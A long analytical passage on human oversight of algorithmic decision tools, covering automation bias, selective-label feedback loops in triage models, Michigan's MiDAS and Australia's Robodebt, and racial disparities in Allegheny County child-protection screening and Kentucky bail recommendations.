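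The second objection is that these policies make poor systems look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm's accuracy and, when critics point out its mistakes, reply that a person makes the final decision. That person is also the easiest to blame if something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he admitted that the technology was wrong 96% of the time.

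Green finds a similar problem in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), where a court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those changes raise the concerns that the court wanted to avoid.

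Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would write a report on whether the use is acceptable in principle, how much discretion the decision requires and how well the algorithm performs. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it requires little and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mainly on software. In mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it improves their decisions.

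Under Green's proposal, an agency that relied on human oversight would also have to show that the oversight works. He suggests experiments with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the system, followed by monitoring after the launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve surveillance technology, after a public meeting, before city departments use it.

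### The cases where override worked

Some of the best evidence against Green's first objection comes from triage. He acknowledges that Allegheny's staff corrected many wrong scores. The Colorado trial, which appeared after his article, found fewer injuries among children whose teams had a score and could ignore it. Nurses at the Canadian emergency department also changed triage levels in ways that matched the patients' later outcomes.

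These reviewers had a caller's account or a patient in front of them. Many of the studies Green cites are experiments with simulated cases, in which participants can't call anyone back or look up an old record. Their findings may therefore apply more to reviewers like Cigna's than to hotline screeners.

Green's proposal holds up fairly well against these objections because it puts the burden of proof on the agency. Colorado's trial is close to the evidence he asks for, although the county ran it with real families. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to assume before anyone has run such a test. His assumption that oversight will fail seems right where reviewers have as little time and information as they did in Poland or at Cigna.

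His second objection fits Poland especially well. In its explanation of the repeal, the government still says that the counsellor made the final decision on each profile, although the override rate was below 1%. The system ended because of a court ruling, complaints from the ombudsman and the data protection authority, and an unfavourable survey of job centres, with little contribution from counsellors' overrides.

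It is less clear whether Green's review process would have stopped the system earlier. The ministry had tested the questionnaire in 2013 on almost 6,000 people at 24 job centres and could have presented that as evidence of quality. But testing a questionnaire doesn't establish whether staff will correct its results once they each have hundreds of clients. Green requires separate evidence on the human step, which might have exposed this gap if the people approving the report had understood why it mattered.

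### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most promising tested remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the system's answer. Green cites two studies in which prompts of this kind improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help, and he says the approach deserves further evaluation. Allegheny's screeners had to rate each case before they saw the score, but the studies of that hotline did not isolate the effect of this rule.

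In the experiments Green reviews, explaining a prediction did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. Showing people how a model works also made them less able to notice its errors. An explanation can make a bad recommendation sound reasonable, and reading it takes time the reviewer could have spent on the file.

Training reduces automation bias somewhat but doesn't remove it, even when people have explicit instructions to verify the output. If a service hopes to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act with a training course, its staff may know about automation bias and still follow a wrong score at the end of a long shift.

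### Remedies that are still mostly proposals

Rules that require reviewers to give reasons are common but have not been well tested. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. The Polish experience suggests that requiring a reason only for overrides discourages reviewers from making them.

The practice of planting test cases comes from airport security, where software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The software records whether the screener notices the weapon and alerts her immediately if she misses it. Screeners therefore see dangerous items much more often than they would otherwise, which may counter the tendency to miss rare targets. Airports have shown that the method is practical for X-ray images, but not whether it would make a caseworker more willing to contradict a score.

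A triage service could use planted cases to find out how far its reviewers follow the score. Suppose it shows reviewers the scores and plants 40 invented urgent contacts among the 4,000 they read in a month, giving a random half a correct high score and the other half a wrong low one. If reviewers escalate 18 of the 20 with high scores but only eight of the 20 with low scores, they are relying heavily on the score. If they escalate 18 of each, they are judging the contacts for themselves. The override rate alone could not distinguish these two possibilities.

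Reading the planted contacts would take four hours, which would otherwise go to 40 real ones. At the middle band's rate, about one of those would be urgent. The service would also have to stop each planted contact before anyone sent an ambulance or visited a family. Written messages are fairly easy to invent, but a telephone line would need actors. Managers should never put a wrong score on a real contact for this purpose. The fault at Allegheny did this by accident. Researchers learned a lot from it, but it could have left children in danger.

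A second reviewer helps only if she can decide independently. In van Terheyden's case, the second Cigna doctor repeated the first doctor's decision, and the reviewer who overturned it worked for another company. A single case is weak evidence, but this one illustrates why a second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision or have to meet the same targets.

Common sense strongly supports limiting reviewers' workloads, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. After profiling ended, Polish job centres told Flaszyńska that they could spend longer with each person and assess them more thoroughly. Unemployment was low at the time, so each counsellor had fewer clients, but the old limits on help had also gone. It is therefore unclear how much the extra time contributed. A service could test the effect of extra time by randomly assigning reviewers six or twelve minutes per case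 and comparing how many planted urgent contacts each group recognises.

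## How an early triage error carries forward

Planted contacts and longer reviews can improve decisions only about cases that reach a reviewer. A mistake at first contact also affects what happens afterwards, including what the service learns about its own accuracy and how the next version of its software handles similar cases.

### Closed cases leave no evidence

Suppose staff at the invented service read the whole high and middle bands and recognise 90% of the urgent contacts in them. Of the 300 urgent contacts in a month, they escalate 243, read and close 27, and never see the 30 in the low band. The service therefore misses 57 urgent contacts, or 19%, although a test of its reviewers would show a 90% catch rate.

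Managers hear about needless escalations much more often than about misses. If reviewers wrongly escalate one in ten of the 3,730 non-urgent contacts they read, visiting staff will find that 373 visits were needless. Nobody visits the 57 people whose urgent contacts the service closed. If one in ten of them calls again or complains, managers learn of about six misses. They therefore see roughly 60 needless visits for every miss, when the true ratio is between six and seven to one. A manager who trusted the records might well make it harder to escalate a contact, which would add to the misses that nobody records.

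### What the next model learns

Developers who retrain a triage model need to know which past cases were urgent, but a service usually finds this out only for cases that somebody examined. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the problem in child welfare, medical testing, policing, lending and financial auditing. A closely related problem in medicine has been known as verification bias since at least 1983. If only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, a study of those patients can be misleading about how well a quicker test works.

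The record of a closed contact may show only that it was closed, and a developer may take this to mean that the contact was not urgent. The table shows the effect on the invented service's data, assuming that visits correct the false alarms.

| Score band | Truly urgent | Recorded as urgent, if unread contacts count as safe | Recorded as urgent, if developers leave unread contacts out |
|---|---|---|---|
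| Low | 30 of 6,000 (0.5%) | 0 of 6,000 (0%) | No records |
| Middle | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 81 of 3,000 (2.7%) | 81 of 3,000 (2.7%) |
| High | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) |
| All | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | 243 of 10,000 (2.4%) | 243 of 4,000 (6.1%) |

If the service labels unread contacts as safe, the next model learns that contacts like those in the low band are never urgent. Suppose 200 low-band contacts a month mention a symptom absent from the original training data, and ten of them are urgent. That is 5%, more than the middle band's average, so a model trained on correct labels would send such contacts to a reviewer. The retrained model instead has 200 examples marked safe after one month and 2,400 after a year. If those labels were right, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.125% of such contacts are urgent. The extra data makes the model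 more confident in its wrong prediction, and the service misses 120 urgent contacts with this symptom over the year.

This is a feedback loop, because the system's decisions determine the data that developers use to build its successor. The 27 contacts that reviewers closed by mistake can start another. If many of them came from people who write calmly about serious symptoms, the next model may rate calm messages lower and move them into the low band. A different reviewer might have caught some of these contacts, but no reviewer would see them there.

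Testing the model on the same records won't reveal the problem. All 243 contacts that the service knows to be urgent came from the high and middle bands, so the old system appears to have sent every urgent contact to a reviewer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related emergencies from electrocardiograms, cites 2023 medical research showing that testing a model only on patients with known outcomes gave a substantially wrong estimate of how it would perform on everyone it was meant for.

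### Attempts to correct for missing outcomes

Developers can avoid the false labels by training only on the 4,000 contacts that staff read. The model then has no examples from the low band and must extrapolate from the other two. Its scores may also be too high, since urgent contacts make up 6.1% of its training data but only 3% of all contacts.

Screeners at a child protection hotline cause a further distortion when they use information that isn't in the records. Suppose two reports look the same on paper, and a screener investigates only the one in which the caller sounded frightened. Investigated families will then tend to be in more danger than families with identical records whose reports she closed. A model trained only on the investigations will therefore overestimate the risk to the families she didn't investigate.

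*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which statisticians can correct for the missing outcomes. First, among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of which to examine must be unrelated to the outcome. Second, every kind of case must have had some chance of being examined. The frightened caller violates the first condition. The invented service's low band violates the second because none of its cases were examined. Statisticians can give extra weight to a rarely examined kind of case, but they need at least some examined cases to do so. Examining a random sample of closed contacts would provide them.

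Another approach, studied in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), uses differences between reviewers' standards. If cases are assigned at random, a cautious screener will investigate some reports that a stricter colleague would have closed, and the results indicate what the stricter colleague is missing. According to the article, an exact answer requires very strong assumptions. At the invented service, this method might reveal something about the 27 contacts that reviewers closed, but not about the 30 that no reviewer saw.

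In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the staff knew. They propose using the decisions on which experts agree. If experienced screeners nearly always close a certain kind of report, the developers can treat it as safe. But if the screeners all make the same mistake, the method turns that mistake into a training label. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated hotlines with different amounts of shared bias and with outcomes recorded only for screened-in calls. A method that combined expert agreement with observed outcomes did best except where it was expected to fail.

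This evidence comes mostly from mathematics, simulations and past records, and it shows that selective labels can cause serious errors in a model's predictions. To measure how quickly a live hotline's misses increase from one retraining to the next, researchers would have to follow up the cases it closed, which hotlines seldom do.

### Errors through successive stages

A case often has to pass through several stages before anyone helps, and it can be closed at any of them. Suppose the visiting staff at the invented service also recognise 90% of the urgent cases they are sent. Of 300 urgent contacts, the system passes 270 to reviewers, the reviewers pass on 243, and the visiting staff recognise about 219. More than a quarter are lost, although each stage recognises 90% of the urgent cases it receives. Even an excellent investigator at the last stage can't recover the cases closed earlier,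 because she never meets the people involved.

If an early stage wrongly accepts a false accusation, later stages can correct the error, but only if they judge the case afresh. For example, 1,000 false accusations might go through three officials in turn, each of whom rejects 90% of those she examines. About one accusation survives if the officials' errors are unrelated, but 100 survive if the second and third officials simply accept the first one's conclusion.

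People more often rely partly on a score than accept it completely. Those who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect known as anchoring. An investigator who knows that a family scored 19 may take an ordinary bruise more seriously than she otherwise would. Allegheny County hides the score from its investigators for this reason, and caseworkers in Colorado did not routinely see the scores, so the results from these places can't show how strong the effect would be.

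Anchoring can also add false labels to the training data. Reviewers at the hypothetical service wrongly escalate 82 high-band contacts a month. If visiting staff knew the scores and recorded a quarter of these contacts as urgent out of caution, about 20 false labels would enter the data each month. These labels would all match the high scores, so the model would look more accurate than it is.

### One fault in thousands of cases

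Different people make different mistakes, so trying again gives a caller some protection. If each hotline worker misjudges one urgent call in ten for unrelated reasons, a caller who reaches three different workers has a one in 1,000 chance of being misjudged every time. Software with a faulty rule will misjudge all three calls if the caller gives the same facts. Noora Health's rule on severe hypertension would have missed the pregnant woman's emergency however often she wrote.

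A good average can hide such a fault, as it did for a small set of the eye photographs that Raghu and colleagues studied. One correction to software fixes the fault for everyone, whereas a manager may have to retrain dozens of people to remove a bad habit. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and Allegheny's faulty queries returned zeros for two and a half years.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

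From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a system called MiDAS accuse people of fraud and start collecting money from them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in a 2020 ruling, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what people had claimed, and flagged any discrepancy.
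2. It sent the person a questionnaire. She had ten days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If she did not reply, or if she chose certain multiple-choice answers, MiDAS found that she had intentionally committed fraud. It had no way of judging intent, and some answers led to this finding even if she had said that her mistake was not deliberate.
4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
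5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then had her tax refunds intercepted. If these did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

Many people never saw the questionnaire, according to allegations summarised in a 2019 appeal ruling on the legal database vLex. MiDAS examined claims going back six years and posted questions to online accounts that people no longer had reason to open.

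The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Altogether it reversed about 44,000, or 70%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher reversal rate, 93%, from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

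In most of the reversed cases, the flag was right that the person had been overpaid, but the person had not intended to commit fraud. The agency had good reason to ask about the discrepancy. Its main mistake was to make a finding of dishonesty when nobody answered.

Findings were reversed less often when an investigator was involved. This suggests that investigators prevented some mistakes, although they may have received different kinds of cases. But 44% of their findings were still wrong by the agency's later standard, so human involvement was far from sufficient to prevent errors.

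### Who could have stopped MiDAS

The agency had its best opportunity before the launch, when CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised it to let the software recommend decisions and have an examiner review them. The agency automated the findings instead. Even CSG's version would have discouraged disagreement, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject the software's recommendation. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive.

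Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that the agency did not follow his advice. In a later ruling in the same case, the district court said it was unclear which of the agency's directors he had told.

Once MiDAS was running, staff could make a fraud finding themselves, but they had to use the same rules. In one plaintiff's case, employees' names appear beside almost every step. The post office returned a notice to the agency as undeliverable, and she later called with a new address. Nobody resent the questionnaire, and two weeks after her call the agency issued another fraud finding, which she eventually overturned in a late appeal. The rules treated a failure to respond as fraud, so an employee who had been free to wait for her answer might have prevented the finding.

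The units that handled cases afterwards did not check the fraud findings. The head of the unit that collected overpayments said she had no power to stop a collection. Her staff told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and call customer service. When someone went bankrupt, other staff assembled the file for the state's lawyers without checking that the finding was valid. Two of the plaintiffs then signed court settlements admitting fraud. Such an admission appears to confirm the computer's finding, but a bankrupt person may have other reasons to sign.

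The agency's director had the automatic fraud findings switched off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The pattern would have been hard to see in any single case, because each finding resembled an ordinary overpayment. The following month, the US Department of Labor warned the agency that an automated system is not allowed to make such decisions.

In June 2023, an appeals court sharply criticised the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's automated system but decided that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). In January 2024, a court approved a settlement in which the state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

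### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government made a simpler mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt system, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, checked for social security overpayments. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the system took tax office income figures for longer periods, averaged them across fortnights, and compared the averages with what people had reported. If someone did not supply further information, the system treated the difference as undeclared income and raised a debt.

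Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, a total of A$13,000, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The system averages the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned A$500 in each. If every dollar of income reduced her benefit by 50 cents, the system would claim A$250 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a false debt of A$3,250.

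The average is correct only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits do casual or part-time work. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge wrote that this should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. Human caseworkers also miscalculate debts, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake about so many people.

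Michigan's agency also spread some people's earnings evenly across weeks. It recorded one plaintiff's wages as $733.45 in each of 13 weeks and charged her for a $362 overpayment in each week. An examiner who read the list might have questioned such regular pay, but the finding went from "pending" to "closed" within seconds.

### Warnings about Robodebt

Officials had objected to Robodebt before it began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) says that one raised concerns in 2014 about the lack of testing. In early 2015, the social services department repeatedly told the department developing the scheme that the law might need to change. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document mentioning this in February 2015 and agreed to further work on the proposal. The officials who understood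 the problem could not stop the scheme. The cabinet could have, but the version of the proposal it later received was misleading, according to the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme.

After the launch, the system depended on recipients to correct its mistakes. The judge observed that many were vulnerable and poorly equipped to understand or challenge a debt. A person who paid because she couldn't prove her old earnings would have looked the same in the records as someone who agreed she owed the money. Some staff told the Royal Commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns.

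The judge saw little evidence in 2021 that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission investigated further and reported in 2023. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* says the commission found that officials pressed ahead with the scheme despite knowing it was unlawful. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, bringing total redress, including cancelled and refunded debts, to about A$2.4 billion.

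The Royal Commission treated the removal of people from the process as a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Restoring human review would have helped only if reviewers could reject the income averaging. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system, lists the scheme's earliest version as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", which suggests that staff were still involved then. A reviewer who only checked that the software had divided by 26 correctly would have approved every false debt. Requiring reviewers to see a payslip or bank statement for each fortnight before approving a debt would have stopped many of them.

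## Unequal treatment by scores, routing and overrides

Robodebt used the same formula for everyone, although it was accurate only for people with steady wages and wrong for many people with casual jobs. Automated triage can similarly treat groups unequally without anyone intending it. The cause may be the score, the rule that determines which contacts a person reads, or what reviewers do with the contacts they read. A service that finds a gap between groups needs to find the cause, because a better model won't help if the problem is with the reviewers.

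### Two groups at the invented service

Suppose 8,000 of the invented service's 10,000 monthly contacts come from group A and 2,000 from group B. In both groups 3% of contacts are urgent, or 240 from A and 60 from B. The service has less complete records on group B, perhaps because many of its members arrived recently, and the model scores a missing history much like one with no past problems. It therefore scores some of B's urgent contacts too low.

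| Score band | A: contacts | A: urgent | B: contacts | B: urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,600 | 16 (0.3%) | 1,400 | 14 (1.0%) |
| Middle | 2,530 | 70 (2.8%) | 470 | 20 (4.3%) |
| High | 870 | 154 (17.7%) | 130 | 26 (20.0%) |
| All | 8,000 | 240 (3.0%) | 2,000 | 60 (3.0%) |

If staff read the whole middle and high bands, nobody sees 16 of A's urgent contacts (7%) or 14 of B's (23%).

The reviewers may also miss a larger share of urgent contacts from one group than from the other. They recognise 90% of the urgent contacts they read overall, but suppose they recognise 92% of those from group A and 80% of those from group B, whose callers more often speak through an interpreter.

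| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent contacts | 240 | 60 |
| Never read | 16 | 14 |
| Read and wrongly closed | 18 | 9 |
| Escalated | 206 | 37 |
| Share missed | 14% | 38% |

The gap in missed contacts is now 24 percentage points. If reviewers recognised 90% of the urgent contacts in both groups, it would be about 15 points, so the reviewers account for roughly nine points of the gap. Three comparisons separate the possible sources of the gap.

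| Possible source | What to compare between the groups | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How often contacts with the same score are urgent | B's low-band contacts are about three times as likely to be urgent as A's |
| Routing rule | How often a person reads contacts with the same score | No difference, because one cut-off applies to everyone |
| Reviewers | How often reviewers escalate urgent contacts with similar scores | 92% for A and 80% for B |

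The routing rule would itself cause unequal treatment if it sent contacts with equal scores to different places, for example by holding back every message that needs translation.

Comparing the scores requires a sample of the unread contacts. Without one, the service's records show 206 urgent contacts among A's 8,000 (2.6%) and 37 among B's 2,000 (1.9%), as if group B had a lower rate of emergencies. A model retrained on those records would probably rate B's contacts even lower.

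Changing the routing rule can help even when the fault is in the score. Suppose 400 low-band contacts have no records, all 400 are from group B, and ten are urgent. The service could send every contact without records to a reviewer, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. The 40 hours needed to review them would have to come from the 400 lowest-scoring middle-band contacts. If eight of those are urgent, six from A and two from B, then 22 of A's urgent contacts (9%) and six of B's (10%) go unread. The gap between the groups nearly disappears, and the service leaves 28 urgent contacts unread instead of 30. This change wouldn't help reviewers understand B's callers, which might require better interpreters or more time per call.

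Where escalation is a burden, the service also has to compare needless escalations across groups. The same group can have more of its emergencies missed and more of its families investigated needlessly.

### Handing over uncertain cases

Sargeant and colleagues cite research showing that deferring uncertain cases to a person can widen gaps in accuracy between groups, even though it sounds like a protection for people about whom the model is less accurate. It can even lower accuracy for the group that already had the lowest accuracy.

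In an invented example, a model decides 1,000 contacts from each of two groups and gets 100 wrong in group A (10%) and 150 wrong in group B (15%). The service then hands over the 200 contacts in each group on which the model is least confident. These include 80 of the 100 errors in group A but only 20 of the 150 in group B, where thin records lead the model to make confident mistakes. The model still decides 800 contacts in each group, and it gets 20 wrong in A (2.5%) and 130 wrong in B (16.3%). The gap in error rates has grown from five points to almost 14. Doku's check, which compares accuracy across ranges of confidence, would reveal this if the service ran it for each group separately.

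A model can also hand over cases from some groups more often than others. Sargeant and colleagues assume that a model's probabilities are right on average for the whole population but not within each group. Suppose a lender hands over every loan application with an entropy above 0.72, which means any predicted risk of default between about 20% and 80%. Two applicants each have a true risk of 10%. The model predicts 10% for the first, an entropy of 0.47, and she gets a quick decision. It predicts 30% for the second, an entropy of 0.88, because few people like her were in the training data, and she waits for a loan officer. Their cases are equally uncertain, and the second applicant waits because the model is wrong about her group, which its developers could correct.

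Some evidence suggests that scarce training data leads to more handovers. When Pesenti and colleagues made one type of galaxy rarer in the training data, its share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the three methods they tested. However, the galaxy types were the categories the model had to tell apart, not groups of people who might belong to either category.

A handover disadvantages the loan applicant, who waits longer, but it could help a caller to the invented service, whose contact would otherwise be closed unread. The same handover rate can therefore disadvantage a group in one service and benefit it in another. A designer has to know how a handover affects people before deciding whether a group gets too many or too few.

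Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group is generally unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender would struggle to defend withholding the prediction if showing it with a warning, as in selective friction, would serve the same purpose. Sargeant and colleagues also question whether a person judges uncertain cases better than the model. In their two examples, credit and the risk of reoffending, the outcome lies in the future, and an official without the prediction is no better placed to predict it than the model.

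Their argument applies only partly to triage. A nurse can phone a caller back and get information the model didn't have. And a warning flag works only if someone opens the case, so a service that closes most contacts automatically would also have to put flagged contacts in a reviewer's queue.

### Allegheny County before and after its tool

The best evidence on what happens to racial gaps when staff get a score comes from child protection. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 reports that Allegheny County was free to close, made between 2010 and September 2019. Before the county launched its scoring tool in August 2016, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving only White children. After the launch, the gap was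 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and 3.1 points smaller afterward.

The gap narrowed most among the highest-risk cases, for which there are two sets of figures. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), reported a fall from 10.6 points to 1.8, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services repeated in its 2024 research summary. That version covered scores of 19 and 20 and data up to the end of 2020. The 2026 version covers scores of 18 to 20, uses only pre-pandemic data and reports a fall from 9.2 points to 3.2, which is still a reduction of about two thirds. The newer figures are the better ones to quote.

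The gap across all scores dropped sharply in the year of the launch but later widened again, while the narrowing in the top band lasted. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the high-risk protocol, which pre-selects an investigation. This is plausible but not certain, because De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated high-risk cases about as often when the fault in the tool had removed the label as when the label was present.

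A gap can close because staff investigate fewer Black families or more White ones. The 2023 version reports that staff appeared to investigate more high-risk White families after the launch. In the 2026 version, the share of reports that staff closed and that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. This suggests that hotline staff had been overlooking some White children in danger. Closing the gap this way may disappoint anyone whose main concern is that the county investigates too many Black families.

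The tool also seems to have made screeners more alike. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated a racial gap for each of 29 screeners who worked both before and after the launch. Several had large gaps before the launch, and the gaps varied much less from screener to screener afterwards.

Comparing the years before and after a launch can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. For removals from home, the researchers had a control group of reports that state law requires the county to investigate regardless of score. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, relative to that group, but the result is significant only at the 10% level. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool and disclose an interest in a data analytics company, so an independent replication would be valuable.

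### Allegheny's staff compared with the tool alone

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The researchers repeated their analysis after the county sent them corrected data in April 2022, and the paper reports both sets of results. In the corrected data, a rule of investigating every child with a high score would have screened in 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of White children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff who used the tool screened in 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

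The difference could arise partly because the rule leads to more investigations overall. But the gap would still be wider than the staff's under a stricter rule that led to far fewer investigations. If only children in the mandatory category were investigated, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children would have been screened in, a gap of 11.7 points.

In the original data, the tool alone appeared 4.5 points more accurate than staff who used it, but in the corrected data it was two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that which is more accurate can't be determined from these data, even for the outcome the tool was built to predict.

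Rittenhouse and colleagues rightly object that the comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without staff. But an agency considering automating its screening needs to know what its staff contribute, and a hypothetical comparison is safer than testing automation on real families.

Stapleton and colleagues also report that the rates before the launch were 50.5% and 42.7%. The gap among all children narrowed only from 7.8 to 7.1 points, much less than Rittenhouse and colleagues found. Stapleton and colleagues counted children rather than reports, and their data start in 2015 instead of 2010. The improvement across all scores apparently depends heavily on the period studied and on what researchers count as a case, while the narrowing among the highest-risk reports is better supported.

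### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In Kentucky, judges' freedom to depart from a recommendation had the opposite effect. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Judges already received a prediction of whether each defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In June 2011, the predictions stayed the same, but judges also began to receive a recommendation not to make defendants at low or moderate risk post money bail to leave jail.

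The recommendations raised the share of these defendants who avoided money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about half. They gave judges no new information about risk, so Albright argues that they had this effect by protecting judges from some of the blame for bad outcomes. If a defendant committed a crime after release, a judge who had followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature that had introduced it.

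Black defendants benefited less than White defendants with identical risk scores, so the gap between them widened. The main reason was that judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation, perhaps because it gave them less political cover there.

A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats Black and White defendants alike. Suppose one county has 900 White and 100 Black defendants, another has 500 of each, and the judge in each county releases 30% without money bail. After receiving the recommendations, the first county's judge releases 50% this way and the second's releases 35%. Across both counties, about 45% of White defendants and 38% of Black defendants are now released without money bail.

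The remedy depends on the kind of difference. Training judges not to discriminate wouldn't help in this example, because neither judge discriminates. The state would need to find out why one judge follows the recommendation much less often than the other. A hotline could have the same problem if the night shift overrode the system more often than the day shift and one group mostly called at night.

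### Why the results don't conflict

The three studies compare different things.

| Study | Comparison | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Staff without a tool and staff with one | Narrower with the tool |
| Stapleton and colleagues | The tool alone and staff with the tool | Narrower with staff |
| Albright | Judges with a prediction and judges who also have a recommendation | Wider with the recommendation |

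Both Allegheny results can be true if staff and the tool make different mistakes. The tool may give a family a high score for its long record even when the caller describes something minor, and staff who read the caller's account can close the report. Staff may dismiss a report about a White family too easily, and a high score may make them look again. Staff using the tool would then produce a smaller racial gap than either staff or the tool alone. In Colorado's randomised trial, the score narrowed racial gaps among low-risk children, which fits this account, though the trial included few Black children. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score led staff to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype.

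Allegheny also differs from Kentucky in who makes the decisions. The county has one hotline, where supervisors must approve the closure of high-risk reports. Kentucky's judges worked in separate courts and answered to different communities, so the same recommendation could have quite different effects in different places. The effect of an override differs too. In Allegheny's top band, it spares a family an investigation, while in Kentucky it means a defendant must pay money or spend time in jail. To find out whether its overrides widen a gap, a service has to look beyond the total for each group to which people's recommendations are overridden and how the override affects those people.

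### Removal from home as a measure of danger

Comparing groups at the same score assumes that the score means the same thing for each group. Critics of Allegheny's tool doubt this because the tool predicts removal from home, which the agency requests and a court orders. If the agency has removed Black children too readily in the past, the model will learn to predict that it will do so again. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research arguing that families in the system face excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and that these biases become embedded in the tool.

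The usual accuracy test, which compares scores with actual removals, can't detect this problem. Suppose 10% of reported children in each of two groups are in serious danger, and the agency removes 60% of the endangered children in one group, 40% in the other, and no other children. Removal rates are then 6% and 4%. A model that predicts removal correctly will pass the test while giving the first group scores one and a half times as high on average.

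Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence from Michigan that removals are unequal in this way. Reports about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than reports about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that difference, so most of it arose at later stages. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite work suggesting that real differences in the risk of maltreatment, linked to poverty, explain much of the overall racial gap. Unequal treatment and differences in risk can both contribute to the gap, and a reader can't tell from a removal record which applies to a given family.

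The tool doesn't use race as a predictor, but it does use records from jails, courts and earlier contact with child protection. If police or caseworkers have watched one community more closely, its families will have longer records and the tool will overstate their risk. This is the opposite of the error in the invented service, where thin records make group B look too safe.

The developers concede that removal decisions may contain errors and biases, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often such errors occur, partly because investigators never see the score. If the errors were equally common before and after the launch, a change in the number of closed reports that preceded a removal is still evidence about the tool. This is a fair defence of the before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't answer the objection to the score itself, because a bias that stays constant over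 time still raises some families' scores.

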